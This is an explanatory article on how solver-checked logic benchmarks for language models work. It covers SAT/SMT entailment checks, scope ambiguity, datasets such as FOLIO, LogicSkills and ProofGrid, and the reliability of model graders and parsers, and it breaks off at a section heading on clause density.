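# Solver-checked benchmarks for logical reasoning in language models: how they work and what they can measure

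## What solver-checked logic benchmarks are and why they were proposed

A solver-checked logic benchmark is a set of reasoning problems for language models in which a solver checks the answers. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints can all be true together, so each problem has an exact formal version. Most of these benchmarks use Z3, which Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner introduced in 2008. Researchers turned to these benchmarks because results on older tests, which were written in English and scored against an answer key, were hard to interpret. A model might give a wrong answer because it reasoned badly or because it took the question in a sense its writer never intended. It could also guess or remember the right answer.

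### Formulas and what a solver does with them

Propositional logic joins statements that are true or false using *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and *if … then* (→). An *if … then* statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. For example, (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true. Adding ∧ ¬q makes it unsatisfiable, because no assignment makes the new formula true. A person can check all four assignments for two variables on paper, but thirty variables have more than a billion. SAT solvers (short for "satisfiability") search these assignments by trying values and backing up whenever they reach a contradiction.

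First-order logic also represents the structure within statements. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is at least one"). "All F are G" becomes ∀x (F(x) → G(x)). Whether this formula is true depends on the world, which here means a finite list of objects and a statement of which properties and relations hold among them. If the only objects are 0 and 1, the formula can be written without a quantifier as (F(0) → G(0)) ∧ (F(1) → G(1)). An ∃ similarly expands into a chain of *ors*. This step, called grounding, turns a first-order question about a given list of objects into a propositional one.

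SMT solvers, including Z3, also handle theories such as arithmetic. For example, they can determine that the constraints x > 3 and x < 4 are unsatisfiable if x must be a whole number but satisfiable if it can be a fraction. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training models to work with Z3, describes how Z3 responds to a formula, which may combine theories such as integers, real numbers, strings and arrays. If Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, it can also return values that make it true. Otherwise it reports "unsatisfiable", "unknown" if its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time, or an error if it cannot parse the input.

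Solvers must sometimes answer "unknown" because no program can decide satisfiability for every first-order formula, as logicians proved in the 1930s. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by fixing a small world in advance, so that grounding leaves a finite number of cases to check, or by keeping to a fragment of the logic that has a complete decision procedure.

### Checking whether a conclusion follows

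Most logic questions ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and a solver does not answer that question directly. It needs a translation. A conclusion C follows from premises P when C is true in every situation in which P is true. Put the other way round, no situation makes P true and C false. So the benchmark hands the solver the premises together with the *denial* of the conclusion:

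C follows from P exactly when P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable.

If the result is "satisfiable", the values the solver returns describe a countermodel, a small situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. It asks whether "a is F" follows from "all F are G" and "a is G". In the paper's nonsense vocabulary, the premises are "all raths are uffish" and "Zindle is uffish", and the proposed conclusion is "Zindle is a rath". One possible world has two objects, 0 and 1. In it, only 0 is F, both objects are G, and the name a refers to 1.

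| Statement | What it amounts to in this world | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All F are G | F(0) → G(0) is "if true then true"; F(1) → G(1) is "if false then true" | true |
| a is G | G(1) | true |
| a is F | F(1) | false |

The conclusion "a is F" does not follow from "all F are G" and "a is G", because both premises hold and the conclusion fails in a world where a is G but not F. If the second premise and the conclusion are swapped, the conclusion does follow. For "all F are G" and "a is F" to be true and "a is G" false, a would have to be F and not G, which the first premise rules out in a world of any size. P ∧ ¬C is therefore unsatisfiable, where P is the conjunction of the premises and C is the conclusion.

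One countermodel is enough to refute an argument, and anyone can check it in a minute. Showing that an argument is valid requires ruling out countermodels of every size, so a failed search among two-object worlds is not enough. A verdict is a bare answer such as "it follows", and a witness is an object that proves the verdict, like the two-object world in the table.

Some benchmarks label each conclusion "true", "false" or "unknown". Choosing the label takes two solver calls, one on the premises with the conclusion denied and one on the premises with the conclusion affirmed. The label is "true" if only the first set is unsatisfiable, "false" if only the second is, and "unknown" if both are satisfiable. If neither is satisfiable, the premises contradict each other and the problem is defective. The label "unknown" means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. It is different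 from Z3's own "unknown" result, which means that Z3 could not determine whether a set is satisfiable.

### One sentence, two right answers

All of this presupposes that everyone agrees on the formula, and English often fails to fix one. Take "Some student read every book." It may mean that a single student got through the whole list:

∃x (Student(x) ∧ ∀y (Book(y) → Read(x, y)))

Or it may mean only that no book went unread:

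∀y (Book(y) → ∃x (Student(x) ∧ Read(x, y)))

Linguists call this a scope ambiguity. Duchier, Gardent and Niehren (2005) illustrate it in *Scope Underspecification* with the sentence "Every yogi has a guru". The formulas for its two readings have the same parts but put the quantifiers in a different order.

A handout by Potts for a Stanford linguistics course describes a world where the two readings of "Some student read every book" differ in truth value. Of the two students, student 1 has read books 1 and 2, and student 2 has read book 3, the only other book. The second formula is true in this world and the first is false. A test might give the sentence as its premise and ask whether it follows that at least one student read both book 1 and book 3. This follows on the first reading but not on the second, for which this world is a countermodel. A language model that takes the second reading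 and answers "does not follow" has reasoned correctly, but it is marked wrong if the answer key uses the first reading.

Barker (2014) points out that for "A man ate every cookie", the reading in which one man ate all the cookies entails the reading in which different men may have eaten them. Anything that follows from the weaker reading therefore follows from the stronger one too, so the ambiguity affects only conclusions that require the stronger reading. But a test writer has to notice the ambiguity to avoid those conclusions.

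There is some evidence that models and people prefer different readings of such sentences. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, put sentences like "A child climbed every tree" after short stories that fitted one reading or the other, and measured how likely the sentence was under each model. English speakers in earlier experiments had preferred the reading with one child, but six of the seven models favoured the reading with different children. All seven were small and old (GPT-2 was one, and the largest had seven billion parameters), so the result is weak evidence about which reading a current system would choose. It does show that a test writer cannot assume a model shares the usual human preference.

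### From English rules to formal worlds

This line of work began with reasoning over English sentences. For *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) wrote a program that generated small logical theories, with up to sixteen facts and nine rules, and derived everything that followed from them. Templates turned the theories into English: "Bob is big", "Big people are rough", "All rough people are green". The model had to say whether "Bob is green" was true. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, reached 99% accuracy after training on such examples. The dataset, known as RuleTaker, labelled any statement the rules could not prove as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. This differs from what logicians mean by "follows", since failing to prove that Bob is kind does not prove that he isn't.

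Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, added a version with the answer "Unknown" and trained a model to give a proof along with its answer. On the questions that needed five steps of inference, their system and an earlier one called PRover each got 99.3% of the answers right. But under a strict matching criterion, 86.4% of ProofWriter's proofs matched a correct reference proof, against 65.1% of PRover's. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) showed that RuleTaker's English rules can express any problem in 3-SAT, a standard form of propositional satisfiability that solvers are built to handle, and used random 3-SAT problems to produce harder theories.

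Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, thought the generated datasets were too limited in both language and logic. RuleTaker has a vocabulary of 101 words, while FOLIO has 4,351 across 1,430 examples, which students and researchers wrote by hand in 980 hours of work. Each English sentence is paired with a first-order logic formula, and an inference engine checked the labels against the formulas. To limit ambiguity, the writers followed conventions such as always using "either … or" to exclude the case where both options are true. They left the language model to work out whether a plain "or" allowed that case.

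In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked FOLIO's 275 validation entries by hand and judged at least one formula wrong in 117 of them (42.5%). But each entry is a story of about six sentences, and one wrong formula is enough to count the whole entry as wrong. They estimate that about 82% of the formulas for individual sentences were right. In 49 entries, the English allowed more than one defensible formula, but the dataset recorded only one. When they ran the original formulas through the solver Z3, the label it derived differed from the published label 18% of the time.

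The errors had lowered models' scores. Brunello and colleagues asked three models to translate the sentences into logic and scored them against the old formulas and then the corrected ones. The score of the best model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. Leaving out the ambiguous entries raised it to 82.7%, though ambiguity may not explain all of this second gain, since ambiguous sentences may also be harder in other ways.

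Generated puzzles can have exact answers without hand-written formulas. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric" determine who lives in which house and what they drink. The program that generates them starts with a finished grid and lists the clues that are true of it. It then tries removing clues one at a time, using a SAT solver to check after each removal that the grid is still the only solution. This is the entailment check again, since a solution is unique when the clues and the denial of that solution are together unsatisfiable. The clues are still in English, but each comes from a template with one fixed meaning.

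Fully formal tasks state the problem without English. In *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026), a model receives several small worlds, each described by a list of facts about predicates named only P, Q, R and S. Some objects in each world are marked, and the model has to write a single formula that is true of the marked objects and no others in every world. In related tasks, the model has to write a rule that picks out the exceptions to a general law, as in *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026), or a proof that a program can check line by line.

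### The case for formal tests

The first argument for using formal logic is that a formula has only one meaning. If a model fails on a list of facts about P and R, the failure can't be explained by a different reading of "some". Removing the words also removes their associations. Batzoglou objects that tests in natural language can "conflate logical competence with linguistic priors", which are habits a model has picked up from the way people write. For example, "All whales are mammals, Moby is a mammal, so Moby is a whale" has the same invalid form as the argument about Zindle, but a reader who knows *Moby-Dick* may accept it because its conclusion is familiar.

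In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) use psychologists' distinction between *fluid* intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, and *crystallized* intelligence, which draws on stored knowledge. Their example is colouring the points of a graph with two colours so that no linked pair matches. Someone who knows that an odd-length cycle makes this impossible can spot one and answer "impossible" without working anything out. They don't object to such shortcuts in practice, but say that shortcuts make the results of a reasoning test harder to interpret.

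When answers are free text, a judge has to decide whether each explanation is sound, and at scale the judge is often another language model. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and warns that models used as judges may reward answers that resemble their own. A solver doesn't judge style. It can also accept correct answers that the test's author didn't anticipate. For example, "there is no F that isn't G" and "all F are G" look very different as formulas, but the solver Z3 can confirm that no situation makes one true and the other false, so they count as the same answer. String matching would reject whichever one differed from the answer key, and a tired human marker might too.

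The last argument is that a generator can make new problems whenever they are needed. Ni and colleagues list contamination among the main faults of current benchmarks, because scores rise without any gain in ability when test questions end up in training data. FOLIO's 1,430 examples took 980 hours of work, and anyone can now download them. Rabern and colleagues produced 200,000 problems for a single training experiment, using the program that had made their test. The designer can also control the structure of each problem, such as the number of objects in a world or the pattern of quantifiers in the rule behind it, and can change one feature while keeping the others fixed. Lin and colleagues list control over complexity as one of four requirements for an ideal logic test, along with separation from domain knowledge, little risk of memorised answers and an objective measure of results.

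### What a formal test may leave out

The opposing worry is that much of what people call reasoning happens before there is any formula to check. Clark and colleagues, who started this line of work, distinguished their task from everyday inference, which covers whatever "a person would typically infer" from a text and so relies on background knowledge and on steps that are not strictly valid. They showed that their model's answers agreed with those of a formal reasoner, but left open whether the model was "reasoning" at all.

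A reader told that a museum is in Lyon and Lyon is in France will conclude that the museum is in France. A solver can't derive this without the added premise that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. While making their dataset, the FOLIO team had to go back and add premises of this sort to their stories. In a formal test, the designer supplies these premises before the model sees the problem. The designer also settles what the terms mean and which facts matter, which may be the hardest parts of a real dispute over a contract or a diagnosis.

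On this view, formal tests lose something by removing ambiguity. Working out from context which student sentence the speaker meant also takes inference, and a test without ambiguous sentences cannot detect a model that is bad at it. This is an issue of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Rabern and colleagues openly accept this limitation, describing their restricted language as a "tradeoff between expressivity and reliable, solver-verifiable evaluation."

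Arkoudas and Batzoglou favour formal tests, but they point out that a model with access to tools can hand a plain satisfiability problem to a SAT solver. They therefore leave such problems out of their benchmark and ask for proofs. Other designers have tried to use both natural language and a solver. *HyperLogic* (2026) starts with the text, which two AI agents separately translate into constraints, and solvers then derive the answers from those constraints.

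## Choosing what the model must hand in and how it is checked

A test designer can turn the argument about Zindle ("all raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; so Zindle is a rath") into several tasks. The model could explain in its own words whether the conclusion follows, or give only the verdict "no". It could hand in a countermodel, such as the two-object world in which the argument fails, or translate the sentences into formulas. If the argument were valid, the model could write a formal proof, in which each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. These tasks differ in how much a model can score by guessing and in how hard the answers are to mark.

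| What the model hands in | How it is graded | What a lucky guess earns | Cost of checking one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text explanation | An expert or another language model reads it | Sometimes full credit, if it sounds right | Expert time, or one or more model calls |
| Verdict | A program compares it with the answer key | Half the marks with two options, a third with three | Almost nothing, since the solver runs only when the designer builds the problem |
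| Witness or countermodel | A program evaluates every formula in the proposed world | Little, unless the world is tiny or the premises are weak | Very little for a small world |
| Formula | A solver compares it with a reference formula, or a program tries it out in given worlds | Next to nothing, except for very simple formulas | A solver call or two, which may time out |
| Formal proof | A proof checker goes through it line by line | Next to nothing | Little computing time, but the designer needs a checker and a proof language |

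Some benchmarks also let the model write a program for a solver to run, so the solver does most of the deduction.

### Free-text explanations

A model can write a free-text explanation without special notation, and any sound reasoning should count. But expert checking is slow and expensive, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often language models make mistakes when they judge explanations in place of experts.

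Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, producing 48 candidate solutions. Experts graded these from 0 to 7. To measure how well two graders agreed, the researchers used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

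Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave i points and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues break down in detail, three graded too generously when given a single attempt, by an average of 1.35 to 2.24 points out of 7. The sample is small and the errors are artificial. Newer models have also overtaken some of the judges, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the gap may be narrower today.

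*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested GPT-5 as a judge of 48 model-written proofs for two hard problems from the same olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgements nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this.

Model judges can also accept a mistake in the question. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the models' "proofs" 0, but nearly every model judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. When a model gave a counterexample to a false problem instead, judges deducted marks for not following the instructions.

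*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports a more favourable result. On 292 model-written proofs, GPT-5's right-or-wrong judgements matched the human label 89.3% of the time, close to a human baseline of 90.4%. The baseline comes from a different set of proofs, so the comparison is rough. Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that marked every proof wrong would have matched the human label 64% of the time.

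These findings are compatible, because the share of bad proofs among those a judge passes depends on how many proofs were good to begin with, as well as on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of good proofs and 90% of bad ones. If 36 proofs in 100 are good, about one in six of the proofs it passes will be bad. If only 5 in 100 are good, it will pass four or five good proofs and nine or ten bad ones, so about two thirds of the proofs it passes will be bad. A hard benchmark is like the second case, at least until models become good at it.

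Model judges also make mistakes on the short deductions in logic tests, which may be easier to judge than olympiad proofs because olympiad proofs are long and skip steps. In *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models must prove a conclusion from everyday-sounding rules, such as "if the research team receives government grant funding, then they complete the study". Three model judges, each with a reference solution, agreed with human annotators (four of the paper's co-authors) on 71% to 84% of the proofs. In the researchers' own method, a language model translated each step into logic and the automated theorem prover Prover9 checked it. This method agreed with the annotators on about 95% of proofs without a reference solution.

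*LogicGraph* gives two examples of how model judges can go wrong. In the first, a judge rejected a valid step that combined several inferences. The model had concluded "not C" directly from "A or B", "if A then not C" and "if B then not C". In the second, a model drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connected them. The judges passed the step, apparently filling in the rule themselves, but Prover9 rejected it. The missing rule was among the problem's premises, so a lenient human marker might also have passed the step. A free-text test needs a standard for how much an answer may leave unstated, and a model judge may apply a different standard from one answer to the next.

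Giving the judge a reference solution has its own drawback, because the judge may mark down a valid argument that takes a different route. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HOLogicBench*, wrote 1,379 problems about legal and reimbursement rules and enumerated every derivation that had no unnecessary parts, finding an average of 192 per problem.

### Verdicts

Verdicts avoid all of these problems because a program can compare "valid" or "invalid" with the answer key. But random guessing gets half of them right. Designers can make guessing less effective, for instance by using matched pairs, two nearly identical formulas of which only one is satisfiable. Correct verdicts reached by bad reasoning are harder to deal with.

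*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a model's answers are right with how often its reasoning steps are valid. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write its reasoning as a list of steps, each naming the statements it relied on and the rule it applied. A solver checked whether each step followed from those statements, and another program checked whether it used the rule correctly. They trained one version with feedback from these checks and one without. On a set of hard logic problems, the version trained without feedback gave the right answer 90.3% of the time, but only 57.7% of its steps passed both checks. The version trained with feedback gave the right answer 92.6% of the time, and 90.2% of its steps passed both checks.

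So a large difference in reasoning quality changed the answer score by only about two points. The step score is harsh, since a step also fails if it names the wrong rule or relies on an earlier step that failed. Even so, someone who saw only the verdicts would have thought the two versions were almost equally good.

### Countermodels and formulas in LogicSkills

A countermodel is harder to guess, though how much harder depends on the argument. The argument about Zindle has 32 possible worlds with two objects: four choices for which objects are raths, four for which are uffish, and two for which object is Zindle. Six of these worlds are countermodels, so a random guess would succeed 19% of the time.

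Countermodels are much harder to guess for most arguments in LogicSkills, the benchmark by Rabern and colleagues that the Zindle example comes from. The sample argument in their prompt has three names, three properties and three relations, so there are about 1.9 trillion possible worlds with three objects. Under two of its premises, everything is exactly one of M, N and O, and there is at least one of each. Only 6 of the 512 ways of assigning these properties satisfy both premises, so a random three-object world has at most a 1.2% chance of being a countermodel.

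LogicSkills has 1,500 problems that test three skills separately. In 600 the model translates a sentence into a formula, in another 600 it judges which conclusions follow from some premises, and in the remaining 300 it builds a countermodel. Half of the translation and validity problems are in plain English. The other half use nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll, so that "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". The countermodel problems are written in formulas instead.

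In a translation problem, the model receives a sentence and a key to the symbols. One of the sentences is "Not all raths will whiffle and no toves chortled at Bungo". With R for "is a rath", W for "will whiffle", T for "is a tove", C for "chortled at" and b for Bungo, a correct answer is:

¬∀x (Rx → Wx) ∧ ¬∃x (Tx ∧ Cxb)

Another is:

∃x (Rx ∧ ¬Wx) ∧ ∀x (Tx → ¬Cxb)

Z3 accepts both. It checks that A ∧ ¬B and B ∧ ¬A are both unsatisfiable, where A is the reference formula and B is the model's.

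For the validity problems, a program draws three to five consistent premises, and Z3 helps to find a conclusion that follows from them. The program adds five conclusions that use the same names and predicates but do not follow. The model has to return exactly the right set of options, so adding a wrong option to the right one counts as an error. Six options have 64 possible subsets, but a model that always returns a single option has a one in six chance of guessing correctly.

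In a countermodel problem, the prompt states that the argument is invalid and asks for a world with the objects 0, 1 and 2 that shows this. The model has to specify which object each name refers to and which objects each predicate applies to. Z3 then checks the answer, and any world in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false counts as correct.

Rabern and colleagues tested ten models. Six of them did as follows, with the first two columns taken from the English version:

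| Model | Judging validity | Translating | Building countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76% | 81% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 99% |

Across both languages, GPT-4o scored 86.3% on judging validity and 10.0% on building countermodels, while o3 scored 98.8% and 98.7%. Only o3 and Qwen3-32B scored above 42% on countermodels. Rabern and colleagues classify both as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Because o3 got almost everything right and newer models have since overtaken it, LogicSkills no longer distinguishes the best models well.

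The nonsense words made little difference. Averaged over the models, validity scores were 83.0% in English and 84.4% with nonsense words, and translation scores were 70.7% and 69.2%. Rabern and colleagues infer that the models were not relying mainly on the meanings of the words. But the English sentences, such as "Every monkey kicked a human", gave the models little chance to use everyday knowledge. An argument whose conclusion is false but familiar, like the one about Moby the whale, would be a harder test.

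### Judging an argument and refuting it

Rabern and colleagues think that judging validity competently requires some check for countermodels. They take GPT-4o's scores as a sign that models like it "may reach correct validity judgments without robustly symbolizing the premises or explicitly constructing countermodels".

A model can also judge validity by looking for a proof. Each validity problem is built from one conclusion that follows and five that do not, so a model that can derive the right one may ignore the others. Such a model could solve these problems without cheating and still be poor at finding countermodels.

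Recognising an answer may also be easier than constructing one. In the validity problems the model chooses from a list, while in the countermodel problems it has to search a very large space and get every detail right. A version of the countermodel task with six worlds to choose from would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o could reliably pick the right world, its 10% score would reflect difficulty with search, and not necessarily a poor grasp of what a countermodel is. The high scores of o3 and Qwen3-32B fit this explanation, since long reasoning lets a model try out a world and revise it, but they would also fit if training had taught these models something new about logic.

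Of the 2,020 wrong answers to countermodel problems, 27.1% had formatting errors, either leaving out part of the world or defining a predicate incorrectly. The other 72.9% were complete worlds that failed to refute the argument, usually because one of the premises was false. If GPT-4o made formatting errors at the average rate, and fixing them made all those answers right, its score would rise from 10% to about 34%, still far below its 86% on validity. Formatting therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

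Rabern and colleagues also tested whether learning two of the skills would improve the third. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 100,000 translation examples, 100,000 countermodel examples, or both. They then evaluated it on 300 English problems for each language-based skill and on the 300 countermodel problems.

| Training examples | Translating | Building countermodels | Judging validity |
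|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Translation | 95.0% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| Countermodels | 4.3% | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Both | 95.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

Training on both skills lowered the validity score by 15 points. Most of this drop came from answers that never chose a conclusion. The model chose one 97.3% of the time before training and only 61.0% of the time after. Some of the trained model's answers copied out the six conclusions or repeated the same few lines of derivation until they ended. When it did choose, it was right 35.0% of the time, against 37.7% before training.

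Rabern and colleagues conclude that the model learned the skills in isolation. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the trained model still failed more than three quarters of the countermodel problems, so it had little skill to transfer. The training data also contained no validity problems or general instructions, and the researchers say that some drift towards the format of the training tasks was to be expected. A better test would use a larger model that had mastered both skills and still answered in the right format.

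### Formal proofs

A countermodel can show only that an argument is invalid. To show that an argument is valid, a language model can write a proof. For example, from p, p → q and q → r, it can derive q from the first two premises and then r from q and the third. A checker only needs to verify that each line follows from the lines it cites.

Many mathematicians write proofs of this kind in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. *FormalProofBench* (2026) gives models graduate-level problems in English with formal versions in Lean 4. A model has up to 40 turns to submit a proof that the kernel accepts. During those turns, it can test its code and search Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics. The result is certain, but the score depends on knowledge of Lean and Mathlib as well as on reasoning.

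Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed their benchmark, ProofGrid, to require as little of that knowledge as possible. Most of its proofs are in NDL, a small language for natural deduction, which builds proofs from premises using a few simple rules. The description of NDL fits in a short prompt, so a model can learn the language from the prompt. Other problems use equational logic, where a proof is just a series of equations. This simplicity narrows the range of logic covered, since the NDL problems use only propositional logic, without quantifiers.

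ProofGrid has 15 tasks. In the proof-writing tasks, the model proves a conclusion from given premises. In proof checking, it decides whether a given proof is correct. In proof masking and gap-filling, it reconstructs the missing parts of an incomplete proof. A few tasks are "frontier challenges" that none of the 24 models in the study could solve.

On the simplest proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with short final answers, the same models scored within four points of each other, at 87.6%, 91.5% and 91%. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%, though OpenAI had reported 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number.

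Arkoudas and Batzoglou see this contrast as a sign that memorised knowledge raises scores on familiar mathematics tests. That may be part of the explanation, but ProofGrid both removes the familiar content and requires a complete proof, whereas the AIME requires only a number. A model that reasons well but makes small errors would do badly on ProofGrid because of the proof requirement alone.

Their proof checker helps to tell these cases apart by overlooking small surface deviations and reporting the first substantive error. They used it to find that the strongest models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in carrying it out. A checker that only passed or failed whole proofs would have given these models the same score of zero as a model with no plan.

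Models also wrote proofs with invalid steps, but rejected the same steps when researchers showed them in isolation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and found a high degree of it even in top models. It supports the simpler explanation of the LogicSkills results, that models can recognise good reasoning more reliably than they can produce it. A high score on checking proofs therefore does not predict a high score on writing them.

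### What a successful check guarantees

A successful check shows that a countermodel or proof is correct for the formulas in the problem, but not that those formulas match the English.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every step behind an answer passes their solver's check, then the premises entail the answer. The proof assumes that the formulas represent the English faithfully, that the premises are consistent, that no step depends on itself, and that the parser (the program that reads the formulas), the solver and the rule checker all work correctly.

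The premises P must be consistent, because if they contradict each other, P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable for every conclusion C, and any conclusion passes the solver's check. Rabern and colleagues avoid this by using only premises that Z3 has found to be jointly satisfiable. A step can also pass the check if it merely repeats a premise or jumps from the premises to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately check whether a step adds something new and whether it follows a recognised rule.

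A wrong formula in the answer key does more damage when a solver does the marking, because a human marker might notice the error. The corrections to FOLIO showed that such errors can be common when people write the formulas by hand. LogicSkills generates each sentence along with its formula, which prevents most of these errors, but a generated sentence can still be ambiguous. The dataset labels sentences like "A monkey chased every human" as "some–all", which suggests that the intended reading has a single monkey. A model that chose the other reading, as most models did for "A child climbed every tree", would give a defensible translation that Z3 would reject as not equivalent to the answer key.

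### Parsing and repair

Before a solver can check an answer, a program has to find it in the model's output and read it. The designer has to decide how this program handles mistakes in notation. For example, a model translating "All F are G" may write "∀x Fx → Gx" instead of "∀x (Fx → Gx)". By the usual conventions, the quantifier in the first formula covers only Fx, so the translation is incorrect. A strict parser would mark it wrong. A lenient one might add the brackets, but knowing what a quantifier covers is part of what a translation task is meant to test.

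Rabern and colleagues chose to be lenient about how answers were written. They used GPT-4o to extract each answer and put it into a standard format, so that "&" and "∧" would count as the same symbol. They then parsed the formulas, repairing them where necessary, before Z3 checked them. This makes a language model part of the marking again, though its job is narrower than judging whether an argument is sound.

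To test this step, the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the extraction had been faithful in a sample of 100 answers. It flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten of the others and found one clear error, in which the tested model had revised its answer partway through and GPT-4o had missed the revision. In one other case, a malformed formula had not been repaired. The researchers put the accuracy of extraction at 98–99%. But GPT-4o had also done the extraction, and a person checked only 15 of the 100 answers. Even if only one of the 100 was wrong, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

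An error rate of 5% would not explain the difference between 10% and 86%, but it could change the ranking of models that are a few points apart. A designer can limit the problem by publishing two scores, one from a strict parser and one after repairs, so readers can see how much of a model's score depends on notation.

### Small worlds and limited logics

Solvers are most reliable on restricted problems. LogicSkills uses only formulas with at most two variables and no "equals" sign, a fragment of first-order logic with a complete decision procedure. This restriction excludes much ordinary reasoning. The premise that would place the Lyon museum in France (if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C) needs three variables, and without "equals", no formula can express that there is exactly one of something.

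Limiting the size of the world can also cause errors. For example, the premises "someone is tall and rich", "someone is tall but not rich", "someone is rich but not tall" and "someone is neither tall nor rich" are consistent, but they require at least four people. A checker that considered only worlds with three objects would find no way to make all four premises true and would wrongly conclude that anything follows from them.

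The countermodel task in LogicSkills has a related risk. An invalid argument might have no countermodel with only three objects, and every language model would then fail the problem however well it reasoned. Rabern and colleagues ruled this out by running another program, a tree proof generator, on all 300 arguments. It found a countermodel with three objects or fewer for each one.

### Unknown results and solver errors

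The safe rule is to accept a step only if the solver finds the premises and the negated conclusion jointly unsatisfiable. Any other result, including a timeout or "unknown", counts as a failure to verify. This rule may reject some valid steps, but it will not accept invalid ones.

A solver can also have bugs. If it wrongly reports "satisfiable", anyone can catch the mistake by checking the world it returns. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is harder to spot, because the solver returns nothing to check unless it also produces a proof. One remedy is to repeat the check with independently written solvers.

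Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale, with 6,129 responses containing 31,588 steps to check. The responses came from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each of which answered the same 681 problems three times. The researchers used the SMT solvers Z3, cvc5 and veriT, along with Isabelle, a proof assistant that confirms a step is valid by proving it, or invalid by finding a countermodel.

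| Checker | Steps it confirmed as valid | Steps it confirmed as invalid | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 18,734 | 12,200 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 18,734 | 12,200 | 0 |
| veriT | 18,734 | 10,960 | 1,240 |
| Isabelle | 18,734 | 12,198 | 2 |

The table leaves out 654 steps that never reached a solver because of problems with the input. On the rest, no two checkers gave contradictory results. All of veriT's 1,240 "unknown" results came from quantified steps that Z3 had found invalid. A benchmark that accepted every step veriT could not refute would therefore have accepted about a tenth of the invalid steps. Zhang and colleagues used the safe rule, and their scores were the same with all four checkers.

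GPT-5.5 also judged 2,000 of the steps, seeing only the formulas and not the solvers' results. It agreed with Z3 on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps for which Z3 had an answer. Model judges can evidently be very accurate when each inference is short and fully formal, so their errors on free text probably have more to do with length and with what the writer leaves unsaid.

The recheck is good evidence that solver bugs did not affect these results. It is weaker evidence for harder problems, since none of the SMT solvers reached the five-second time limit on any step. It also could not detect formulas that misrepresented the English, because all four checkers worked from the same formulas. The 654 input errors were also the same for every checker: 525 formulas that the parser could not read, 128 references to statements that did not exist, and one duplicate label.

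## Scoring yes-or-no answers so that guessing does not pay

In many benchmarks, the model still gives only a yes-or-no answer. In the simplest, it must decide whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. The designer can generate formulas at random and use a solver to find the right answers. But most of the formulas may turn out to have the same answer, and a model can then score well by giving that answer every time.

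### Clause density and the satisfiability threshold

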